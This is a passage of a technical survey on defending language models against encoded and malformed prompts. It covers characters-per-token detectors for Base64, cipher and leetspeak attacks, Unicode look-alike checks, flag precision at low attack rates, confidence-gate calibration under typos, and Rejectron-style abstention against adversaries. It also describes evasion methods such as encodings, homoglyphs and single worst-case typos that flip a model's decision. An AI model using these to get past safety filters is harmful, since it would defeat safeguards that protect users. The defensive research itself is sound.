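Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. This takes less computation, and almost none beyond the tokenizing that a language model has to do anyway. Ordinary English has a high ratio because common words have their own tokens. For example, a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

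Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: Base64, binary, reversed text, the letter-shift cipher and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. They tested the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. With the best thresholds, which were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, the method classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

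The filter was 99.8% accurate, but about 84% of the test texts were encoded, so it could have flagged up to about 1.2% of the ordinary prompts if every error was a false alarm. The results for separate encodings allow a closer estimate. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of Base64, binary, the cipher and leetspeak, and about half the texts in each comparison were ordinary. The identical figures suggest that the filter wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time, which would put its false alarm rate at about 0.8%. The same reasoning gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

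These estimates apply to English. Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the threshold can't separate it from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second check with the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which was trained almost entirely on English text. It often needs more than one token for a single Chinese character, and each token, when decoded separately, produces at least one character. The three-character greeting 你好吗 takes six GPT-2 tokens, so the decoded pieces have at least six characters, twice the original length or more. For English and Base64, the pieces add up to exactly the original length. If the pieces add up to more than that, the system treats the text as another script and does not apply the English threshold. This prevents false alarms, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, so they have not shown that the method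 can detect attacks in those languages.

They did not test typing errors either, and a short message with many of them could fall below the threshold. "What is the capital of France?" has 30 characters and would typically take seven tokens, an average of 4.3 characters per token. If each of the three misspelled words in "What is thr capitsl of Frande?" becomes two tokens, the average is 3.0, which just passes. If each becomes three, the average is 2.3, and the filter flags a readable question. A few typos would have much less effect in a longer message.

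For prompts that mix plain and encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the same test to a sliding window of five tokens. They give an example but no false-alarm rate, which could be considerably higher than for whole prompts. Prices, dates and formulas often produce several very short tokens in a row, and a long document has hundreds of windows where this can happen.

The number of characters per token can reveal text that perplexity misses. On three small models, Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones. One likely reason is that some encodings are repetitive, so after a few groups of binary digits a model can easily predict more zeros and ones. Perplexity may work better than characters per token on optimised gibberish. The sample Shi and colleagues print contains many whole English words and programming terms in a meaningless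 order, so its perplexity is high but its number of characters per token is probably fairly normal. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of text would need both filters.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

A program can also check for suspicious characters directly. Unicode, the international standard for text, records which script each character belongs to. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) specifies several checks that use these records. A mixed-script check flags text whose letters don't all belong to one script. In the France question with Cyrillic letters, it flags "capital" and "France" because each word mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.

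A word written entirely in look-alike letters passes that check. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, contains only Cyrillic letters but looks like the English word "cop". A program can catch such words by replacing each character with a standard look-alike to produce a "skeleton" of the string. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, as "сор" and "cop" do.

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the mixed-script check in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of watermarks (hidden marks that show where a text came from). On English sentences from a standard translation test, the check flagged none of the original words. It flagged 94.7% of words after the researchers replaced every character they could with a look-alike, but only 0.5% when they avoided replacements that would put two scripts in the same word.

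Another reason that test produced no false alarms is that its text was edited prose. The Unicode Consortium wrote its checks for identifiers, such as web addresses and account names, where impersonation is a serious risk and a blocked user can choose another name. It states that a character excluded from identifiers can still be used in general text. When applied to prompts, the checks will flag some normal writing, such as a physics student's "Δt", which combines a Greek letter and a Latin letter in one word.

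A filter that flags every invisible character would also flag some ordinary text. The standard restricts these characters in identifiers by default, but it describes contexts in which a system can allow them, because they can change the meaning of a word. One of its Farsi examples means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner and "names" without it. Sinhala writers need an invisible joiner to write "Sri Lanka" acceptably.

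Language models can also produce unusual spaces. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The spaces looked ordinary and remained when the text was pasted into Google Docs. OpenAI described them as a side effect of training. A user who pastes such an answer into a new prompt could trigger a strict filter without typing anything odd.

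Using a long list to replace look-alike characters can also cause false alarms in the program that reads the text next. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text after replacing look-alike letters. The Unicode Consortium's full list removed 98% of the substituted characters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs removed only 62%. But on clean human-written text, the full list made four of the nine detectors more likely to label the text AI-written, and the short table did so for none. The full list merges characters that both appear in ordinary English, such as the digit 1 and the letter l. It turns "10 mg" into "lO rng", which is useful for comparing two strings but garbles the text if used as a replacement.

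### What a flag is worth

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many more wrong flags than right ones, because ordinary prompts far outnumber hostile ones on most services. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is hostile. Then 100,000 prompts include 100 hostile ones and 99,900 ordinary ones. If a detector catches all 100 hostile prompts but also flags 8.9% of the ordinary ones, it raises 8,991 flags, and about 1 in 90 is right. If it flags only 0.2% of the ordinary ones, it raises about 300 flags, and about 1 in 3 is right.

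The table shows the same calculation for some of the measured rates. The calculation assumes that every hostile prompt is of the kind the detector targets, which favours the detectors.

| Detector | Hostile prompts caught, of 100 | Ordinary prompts flagged, of 99,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity (Jain and colleagues) | 100 | 8,891 (8.9%) | 1 in 90 |
| Whole-prompt perplexity (Jain and colleagues) | 100 | 6,294 (6.3%) | 1 in 64 |
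| Perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 75 | 999 (1%) | 1 in 14 |
| Characters per token, Qwen 3 tokenizer (Zychlinski and Kainan, false alarms estimated) | 100 | 799 (0.8%) | 1 in 9 |
| Hypothetical detector | 100 | 200 (0.2%) | 1 in 3 |

A service that declined every prompt flagged by the windowed filter would turn away about 89 honest people for each attacker it stopped. Under a version of Chow's rule that includes harm from misuse, and ignoring the chance of a wrong answer, a flag would justify declining only if answering a hostile sender did about 90 times as much harm as turning away an honest one. Whether it does that much harm depends mostly on what the message asks for.

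The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common attacks are on the service. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite estimates that 3% to 10% of inputs in large deployment logs are toxic or unsafe. If 4.2% of prompts were attacks the windowed filter could detect, about 1 flag in 3 would be correct, even with a false-alarm rate of 8.9%. But much of the toxic material in those logs is presumably in plain words, which such a filter ignores, so detectable attacks probably make up a much smaller share of prompts.

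Benchmarks often contain as many attacks as ordinary prompts, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be in use. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector on Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, compared with 55% to 66% for the windowed filters. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 260 of its flags would be correct. The detector would probably do better on real traffic, because the ordinary prompts in the test were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, but its precision would still be far below 80%.

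In all these figures, an ordinary prompt is one that isn't encoded or garbled, but some honest prompts are. Suppose 1% of honest prompts contain Base64 from a log or an email attachment. A characters-per-token filter will correctly flag nearly all of them as encoded. But if the system treats its flags as evidence of hostility, the false positive rate among honest prompts rises from 0.8% to about 1.8%, and only 1 in 19 flagged prompts comes from an attacker.

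*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, pairs disguised attacks with harmless messages in the same form. The harmless messages include a request to decode a Base64 string that decodes to "Hello World", a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses, and a query about the delivery of order A7B3D. A filter that relies on form alone treats both messages in a pair the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

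A system can still use a detector that needs little compute to decide which prompts need a closer look. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, they sent a prompt to Llama Guard only if their detector's score was high enough. This cut calls to one version of Llama Guard by 42% and to another by 34%, with about the same overall detection quality as checking every prompt. Each Llama Guard check took about half a second on their hardware, so a false alarm means only a short delay for an honest user if Llama Guard then judges the prompt correctly.

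## Whether confidence scores give warning when the input is damaged

A detector of strange characters measures how odd a message looks, but Chow's rule depends on the chance that the answer is wrong. The usual way to estimate that chance is from the model's confidence, a number attached to each answer. A confidence gate answers only when that number is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the message to a person. When damaged text makes a model wrong more often, the gate can stop many of the extra errors without a detector if confidence falls to match, but it lets them through if confidence stays high.

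A language model's confidence can be read from the probabilities it gives its own tokens, a percentage it states when asked, or signs of doubt such as hedging (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). These measures can disagree, so checking one doesn't show that the others are reliable. Published figures seldom help with these checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they add that they may have missed isolated cases.

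### Calibration, ranking and promised accuracy

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right, over groups of answers. If a model gives 80% confidence to 500 answers, about 400 of them should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

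$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.
$$

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Alshaalan and Rodrigues used to score detectors. Applied to confidence, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is again the level of chance. Adding the same amount to every confidence score can ruin calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged.

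The accuracy of the answers that pass the confidence threshold matters most to a user. A designer might choose a threshold and promise that at least 95% of the answers above it will be right, which means a selective risk of at most 5%.

Any of these properties can hold while another fails. The table gives some invented systems, each answering 1,000 questions.

| System | Confidence and results | Calibration error | AUROC | Promise of 95% |
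|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on every answer; 700 right | 0 | 0.50 | No threshold can keep it |
| B | 0.99 on 700 right answers; 0.98 on 300 wrong ones | 0.287 | 1.00 | Kept with a threshold of 0.985 |
| C, clean text | 0.96 on 800 answers, 768 right; 0.60 on 200, 120 right | 0 | 0.79 | Kept with a threshold of 0.9 (96% right) |
| C, damaged text | The same confidence; 752 and 120 right | 0.016 | 0.74 | Broken at the same threshold (94% right) |

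System A, an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help decide which answers to withhold. System B is badly overconfident, yet withholding answers below a confidence threshold works perfectly. In system C, damage to the text has turned 16 right answers into wrong ones without changing their confidence scores. The designer's promise no longer holds, even though calibration error is still very low and the scores are only slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

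The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all of a model's confidence scores with a single setting fitted on labelled examples. It changes the order of the answers little or not at all, so it can't help a model that ranks them badly. It can also stop working when the distribution of inputs shifts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) cites 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues as earlier evidence of this.

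### Typing errors and a promise of 95%

Brom measured all three properties on two decision models. A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't write replies, so the results apply to chat models only by analogy. The models were Jev 1.13, which is available only through its vendor's online interface, and Laya, which is open. Their task was to choose, from five options, what a user wanted from a short command such as "open temperature". Brom tested Laya both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on labelled examples of this task. Brom used 2,000 commands in Portuguese and 2,000 in English, half for setting thresholds and half for measuring results.

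On clean Portuguese text, Jev and the fine-tuned Laya both had a calibration error of about 0.02, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93 respectively. Even so, the obvious way to set a confidence threshold worked badly. It takes the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers in the sample were right, but such a threshold often meets the target by luck. When the target was hard enough to matter, the true accuracy fell below it for roughly half of the samples.

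A safer rule asks for enough evidence that the true accuracy is above the target. Suppose that $n$ answers in the sample are above the threshold and all of them are right. If every level of accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true accuracy is below $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{n+1}$. To get this down to 5%, the designer needs

$$
n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \alpha} - 1,
$$

which is 58 answers for a promise of 95% and 298 for 99%. Every error in the sample raises the number. Brom compared several rules of this kind in 190 evaluations where the test messages resembled the sample. One of them, Learn then Test, kept the risk of a broken promise within the permitted 5% every time. The obvious method exceeded it in 147.

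Brom then damaged the test messages without changing the thresholds. Some versions had typing errors in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, such as hitting a neighbouring key or omitting, doubling or swapping letters. A mixed version also had swapped words, missing accents, and lower-case text without punctuation. The table gives results for the mixed version with errors in 10% of words. The last two columns show how many of 1,000 thresholds, each set on a different sample of clean messages, gave less than 95% accuracy.

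| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise | Thresholds that failed, clean | Thresholds that failed, mixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
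| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Brom writes that the promise held for every system on clean text, although the released Laya's 18% in Portuguese is an exception. Across both languages, twelve conditions had typing errors or mixed noise. The promise failed in 11 of them for the fine-tuned Laya, with 95% to 100% of thresholds failing, and in 9 for Jev, with 13% to 81% failing. Learn then Test did no better, because its guarantee holds only when new messages resemble the sample.

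Accuracy losses of one to three percentage points were enough to push accepted answers below the target because there was so little slack, Brom's term for the gap between the accuracy of accepted answers and the target. On clean Portuguese text, a gate with a 95% target accepted about 999 of every 1,000 answers from the fine-tuned Laya and 975 from Jev. The gates rejected so few answers that once a model's overall accuracy fell below 95%, its accepted answers were very likely to miss the target too.

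The thresholds were too low to stop the new errors, but confidence may still have fallen on the messages that the models misread, so the result is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it first seems. The released Laya's performance in English is consistent with this. It was right on only 81.6% of clean messages, so its thresholds had to hold back at least 14% of them to reach 95% accuracy on the rest, and only 18% of those thresholds failed under noise. The fine-tuned version was far more accurate, and 97% of its thresholds failed. In Portuguese, however, the released Laya also needed strict thresholds, and 98% of them failed under noise, so strictness alone isn't enough.

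A guarantee can also fail when the input is undamaged. When Brom tested the fine-tuned Laya on new Portuguese messages from the same collection, its accuracy was one point lower than on the original ones. On the new messages, a 99% guarantee set with Learn then Test failed for 30% of samples.

Whether a change damages an input depends on which features the model has learned to use. Brom fine-tuned another copy of Laya to tell real Portuguese news articles from fake ones. Typing errors lowered its accuracy by half a point, but removing the punctuation lowered it by 34 points, even though every word was still there and a person would hardly call the text malformed. The model had come to rely on quotation marks and exclamation marks, which were more common in the fake articles.

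Adding noise to the training data helps somewhat. Brom fine-tuned Laya again with half of the examples randomly damaged, which required no new labels. Accuracy on clean text stayed about the same. Under mixed noise, accuracy rose by 0.8 points in English and from 93.0% to 94.6% in Portuguese. The Portuguese gain recovered about half of the loss from the clean-text accuracy of 96.4%. But a gate that accepted nearly every noisy Portuguese message would still fall short of the promised 95% accuracy.

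### A single badly placed typo

Random typos are mostly harmless, so Brom also searched for the most damaging ones. For each of 200 Portuguese messages, the search picked the typo that most reduced the fine-tuned Laya's confidence in its original decision. One typo changed the decision on 27.5% of messages, two changed it on 59%, and three on 77.5%. For the released Laya, a single typo changed the decision on 69%. In English, the typo in "open temprature" changed the fine-tuned model's decision from a weather query to playing music. Brom did not run this test on Jev.

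Among the decisions that changed, the median confidence on the clean message was 0.9999. Very high confidence in a decision therefore doesn't show that it would survive a typo or tampering.

A gate receives only the damaged message, so it has to rely on the model's confidence after the typo. In the three examples Brom prints, the new, wrong decisions had confidence of 0.33, 0.90 and 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 would have stopped all three. Three examples can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a strict gate would catch some of these errors.

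### The same threshold in other languages

Brom used MASSIVE, a collection of the same commands in 52 locales (languages as used in particular regions). Brom set Jev's threshold on American English and applied it to the other 51. Jev fell short of the promised 95% in 43 of them. Its accuracy was up to 9.4 points lower than in English, with the largest losses in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

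English exceeded the guaranteed level by 1.2 points. The guarantee held in every locale that lost 1.1 points or less and failed in every locale that lost 1.2 or more. Text in a foreign language isn't malformed, but the same arithmetic applies to typos.

Jev's calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all of these languages, so a developer who checked only calibration would have found nothing wrong. Confidence did give some warning, though. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so where Jev's accuracy fell by nine points, its average confidence must have fallen by several points too. This drop had little effect because the threshold from English was low enough to accept nearly everything.

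Setting a separate threshold for each language helped Laya. With Learn then Test, the released version met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 locales, but in the median locale the gate accepted only 45 of every 1,000 answers. The obvious method accepted 257 of every 1,000 but met the guarantee in just 3 locales.

### What a stricter gate costs

If people review the answers that a gate holds back, the designer can count how many extra reviews it takes to avoid one error. Brom made this calculation on clean text. For the fine-tuned Laya and a promise of 99%, replacing the obvious method with one of the safer rules required about 14 extra reviews per avoided error. The safer rule is worth using if a wrong action is worse than doing about 14 extra reviews, which means a ratio $W/D$ above about 14 in the notation of Chow's rule.

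Jev required 78 to 92 reviews, largely because its interface rounds probabilities to two decimal places. About three quarters of its answers are reported with a probability of exactly 1.00, and no threshold can separate them. In Portuguese, 724 of the 728 answers at 1.00 were right, so any threshold that catches the four wrong answers must hold back all 728.

The first reviews remove many more errors than later ones. Jev got 53 of 1,000 Portuguese messages wrong. Sending the 100 messages in which it had least confidence for review removed 32 of these errors, or one for about every three reviews. For the fine-tuned Laya, the same step removed 19 of 27 errors, or one for about every five reviews. Reviewing the next 100 messages removed one error for about every six reviews for Jev and every 25 for Laya.

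Handing over 100 of the 1,000 messages might have kept both Jev and Laya above a promised accuracy of 95% despite the noise. Jev has 21 errors in the remaining 900 answers, an accuracy of 97.7%, and Laya has 8, an accuracy of 99.1%. These are 2.7 and 4.1 points above the promised accuracy, and the mixed noise in the table above lowered their accuracy in Portuguese by 1.1 and 3.4 points. This is only an estimate from averages, since the accepted answers could lose more or less accuracy than the rest.

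### Confidence in an answer to the wrong problem

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, give a less encouraging result for models that write their own answers. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a hidden answer and reveal it over several steps instead of writing one token after another. One of these, LLaDA-8B, attempted 400 GSM8K maths problems, first clean and then with swapped letters. Its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence only fell from 98.8% to 98.2%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, dropped from 0.67 to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

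Temperature scaling cut the calibration error on damaged problems from 0.61 to 0.13 but left AUROC unchanged. Yadav and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal states, and it recognised damaged text almost perfectly. Used as a measure of confidence, the detector's score had a calibration error of only 0.012, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.53. Knowing that a problem is full of typos is very little help in identifying which answers to such problems are wrong, which limits how much any detector of malformed text can help decide whether to abstain.

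Under noise, the confidence scores of ordinary language models also ranked answers somewhat less accurately. On the same problems, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.62 to 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The diffusion models had lower AUROCs under noise, but of the four comparisons between the two families, only Llama's lead over the diffusion model DREAM-7B was statistically clear.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns the damaged text into some coherent problem and solves that, and that its confidence reflects how consistent the solution is. A model that reads 61 eggs as 16 can then have good reason to be confident, because it has solved the altered problem correctly. When asked to rewrite the damaged problems, LLaDA recovered about 74% of the numbers and Llama about 69%, so neither had simply failed to read them. Yet LLaDA's average confidence was 98.3% on its wrong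 answers and 98.6% on its right ones. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Altered numbers also can't be the full explanation, since AUROC was only 0.55 on the problems whose numbers had all survived.

LLaDA's internal states still held some of the information missing from its confidence scores. Yadav and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from those states while the model wrote an answer, whether the answer was right. With 200 labelled examples, the classifier raised AUROC on damaged problems from 0.58 to 0.67, about the level of the model's own confidence on clean text. The practical gain was modest. When the system kept only the half of the answers with the highest scores, using the classifier instead of the model's confidence lowered the error rate from 57.5% to 49.5%, which is still too high to promise any useful level of accuracy.

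The readout must also be retrained for each kind of task. It improved ranking on 5 of 11 tests and worsened it on one. On GSM8K, the average gain over four random draws of noise was not statistically significant. Asking the model the same question again and checking whether the answers agreed worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71 for one extra answer and 0.84 for ten. Ten extra answers to every question would be expensive for a service with many users, but a system could reserve them for messages that a low-compute detector has flagged.

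Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment with real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which changed about 16% of words and no numbers. AUROC was 0.63 for the model's confidence and 0.78 for the readout. LLaDA solved 76.5% of the misspelled problems but only 56.0% of the clean problems in the main experiment, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The readout's advantage within this run is therefore better evidence than the small fall in the AUROC for confidence, from 0.67 on clean text to 0.63.

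### Larger models and confidence stated in words

Larger models seem to change fewer of their decisions when the input contains typos. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With typos in 20% of the longer words, the smallest model changed 17% of its decisions. A model with 4 billion parameters changed 8.3%, and two models with 9 billion changed 8.3% and 5.0%. Words such as "not" were left unchanged, so the correct answers stayed the same.

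The smallest model lost 10 points of accuracy on this task, while its calibration error rose by 0.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Delaunay also used a test with no typos, in which the two sentences share most of their words but often differ in meaning. This raised the smallest model's calibration error much more, from 0.04 on the ordinary sentences to 0.21. A system that checks only for strange characters would miss this overconfidence.

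Delaunay also found that these models return a field called "confidence" that measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not the probability of the chosen option. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, most of the models report a confidence of 0.632. A designer who uses Chow's rule to set an 80% threshold for answering, and mistakenly applies it to this field, would reject an answer with a probability of nearly 90%.

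Typos also change the confidence that chat models state in words. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, chose typos that lowered the confidence stated by Llama-3-8B. Across three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, average confidence fell by 4 to 8 points in ten of the twelve combinations, and by 13 and 23 points in the other two. Random typos would presumably change it less.

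A confidence gate can catch damaged input only if confidence falls, and these falls were small relative to the damage. On medical questions with step-by-step reasoning, the typos changed 98% of the answers that had been right, while average confidence fell only from 89.1% to 84.3%. A gate set at 80% could still have let most of the new answers through. Llama-3-8B is now an old, small model, and a current one may well do better. None of these experiments tested a leading chat model from 2026, so a developer who wants to use one behind a gate would need to measure how its confidence changes when the input is damaged.

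### What a gate needs on malformed text

Most importantly, the sample used to set the confidence threshold should contain the same kinds of damage as real inputs. If a tenth of real messages come from phones and are full of typos, the same should be true of the sample. Even then, a system can satisfy an overall accuracy guarantee while failing on one group. Suppose that 90% of accepted answers are to clean messages and 97% of those are right, while the other 10% are to damaged messages and 80% of those are right. Overall accuracy is 95.3%, which satisfies a 95% guarantee, but one in five answers to damaged messages is wrong. A separate threshold for each kind of damage would avoid this, given enough labelled examples.

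The number of accepted answers needed depends on how close the accuracy is to the target. By the same calculation as before, 58 accepted answers are enough to support a promise of 95% accuracy if all of them are right. The designer needs about 150 if 98% are right, and about 1,300 if 96% are right. The designer may not have that many examples of rare kinds of damage, and the gate should then hand those messages over until somebody has collected enough.

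For a threshold to help, the confidence score must also tend to rank correct answers to damaged text above wrong ones. The designer should measure AUROC on damaged messages alone. If it is close to 0.5, as it was for the diffusion models, neither a threshold nor temperature scaling will help, and the system needs a different score, such as agreement between repeated answers.

A good confidence score still can't recover information that the text has lost. Brom proves that no rule for accepting answers can make them more accurate than the input allows, and that extra information never lowers this limit. If a scanner has erased a digit, even with a perfect rule the model can only decline to answer, whereas asking the sender might recover the digit. Low confidence can mean either that the message is unclear or that the model lacks the knowledge. Wen and colleagues score these separately, but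 standard calibration measures don't distinguish them, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A system that has to choose between asking and declining therefore needs a separate estimate of whether the message is readable.

The threshold needs regular checks because messages change. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 messages in which new topics appeared or some labels changed meaning partway through. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was below the promised 95% in 94% to 96% of the later batches of 500. Resetting the threshold for each batch reduced this to 37% for new topics and 21% for changed labels. However, people had to label 302 of every 1,000 messages for new topics and 572 for changed labels, which would be too many for automation to be worthwhile for many services.

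Even a carefully maintained confidence threshold is reliable only for messages like those in the sample used to set it. Developers can sample accidental typos in advance, but an attacker can keep trying different alterations until one gets past the threshold.

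## What abstention can guarantee against an adversary

A model that must answer every message can't be safe against an attacker, however accurate it normally is. Suppose it gets 99% of ordinary messages right. An attacker who finds one message it gets wrong can send that message a thousand times, and every answer will be wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Beyond Perturbations* to explain why a system that faces arbitrary inputs needs the option to decline. Better training makes such messages harder to find, but an attacker can still succeed by finding one.

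A fixed confidence threshold stops many wrong answers, but it treats the thousandth copy of a message the same as the first, so an attacker who gets one wrong answer past it can reuse the same input. Each copy may look ordinary, and the repetition may be the only sign of an attack. To detect it, a system has to compare new inputs with each other and with its training examples.

### Few errors on any inputs, few rejections of ordinary ones

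Goldwasser and colleagues call their approach PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs. Q is the distribution of the inputs the system later receives, and it can be any distribution. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, then produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs to answer. The system rejects every input outside $S$.

Let $\text{rej}_P$ be the share of inputs from P that the system rejects, and $\text{err}_Q$ the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly. A PQ learner can ensure, given enough examples, that

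$$
\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q \le \epsilon
$$

with high probability, for any small $\epsilon$ and any P and Q.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the system will face Q, because no algorithm can promise few rejections on every possible Q. If Q is a flood of attacks, the right response may be to reject nearly all of it. The limit on P protects people whose messages resemble the training examples, including people who send typos and pasted logs if the examples contain them. If the examples don't contain typos, a system could reject every message with one and still satisfy the guarantee.

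### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the training examples leave the answer open. Take a task in which the input is a single number. The right answer is "yes" if the number lies in a certain interval and "no" otherwise, but the learner doesn't know where the interval starts or ends. The training examples are "no" at 10 and 20, "yes" at 40, 50 and 60, and "no" at 80 and 90. Rejectron also receives 100 unlabelled test inputs, and its error limit $\epsilon$ is 5%. It then takes these steps:

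1. It fits a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training examples, such as "yes" from 40 to 60.
2. It looks for another interval that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. "Yes" from 21 to 79 would be a good choice.
3. If the two disagree on more than 5% of the test inputs, it rejects every number on which they disagree. Here that means the numbers from 21 up to 40 and from just above 60 to 79.
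4. It repeats the search on the inputs it still accepts, and stops when the largest disagreement is 5% or less.

Suppose the true interval ends at 75. An attacker discovers that $h$ wrongly answers "no" at 70 and sends that number 30 times among the 100 test inputs. The interval in step 2 disagrees with $h$ on all 30 copies, so Rejectron rejects them. It then stops, because every interval that fits the training examples contains 40 to 60 and excludes 20 and 80. If the attacker had sent 70 only three times, and no other test inputs had fallen in the gaps, Rejectron would have answered all three wrongly, because it rejects odd inputs only when there are enough of them.

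The method works even if the training examples contain no "yes". Suppose the examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all labelled "no", so $h$ always answers "no". The true interval could still lie between two neighbouring whole numbers. If 30 test inputs fall between 47 and 48, and no other gap contains more than four, Rejectron rejects those 30 and then stops. Wherever the true interval lies, at most four of the 100 test inputs get a wrong answer.

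To compare candidates in step 2, Rejectron gives each classifier $c$ the score

$$
s(c) = \text{(share of accepted test inputs)} - (n+1)\,\text{(share of training inputs)},
$$

where each share counts the inputs on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, out of all $n$ test or training inputs. (The algorithm normally uses equal numbers of both.) One disagreement on a training example costs $(n+1)/n$, which is more than a classifier could gain by disagreeing on the entire test batch. The search needs no special method. The designer gives the accepted test inputs the opposite of $h$'s labels, adds $n+1$ copies of each training example, and runs ordinary training on the result.

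Errors are limited because the correct rule is one of the candidates. It fits every training example, so if $h$ were wrong on more than 5% of the test inputs and still accepted them, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs and the search would continue. Each round rejects more than 5% of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 20 rounds. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, and a simple rule that accepts thousands of examples from P is unlikely to reject many new ones from P.

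"Simple" has an exact meaning here, the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. For a class of VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both the errors on the test batch and the rejections of unmodified inputs are at most

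$$
\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.
$$

This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm, and chooses the test inputs accordingly. For intervals and $\delta = 5\%$, the limit is 7.6% with 10,000 examples of each kind and 0.9% with a million. Halving the limit takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement for extra examples for every class.

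### How many new inputs the system may reject

A limit on rejections of ordinary inputs also says something about Q if the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures how far apart they are. It is the smallest share of inputs from P that would have to change to turn them into a sample from Q, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

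$$
\text{rej}_Q \le \text{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{\text{TV}}.
$$

This is because we can produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and changing it with probability $|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}$. The system can reject the result only if it would have rejected the original or if the input changed. If it rejects 1% of inputs from P and the distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% of inputs from Q. The bound is the same whether the rejected inputs are nearly all attacks or nearly all from honest people whose way of writing was missing from the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about unequal rejection.

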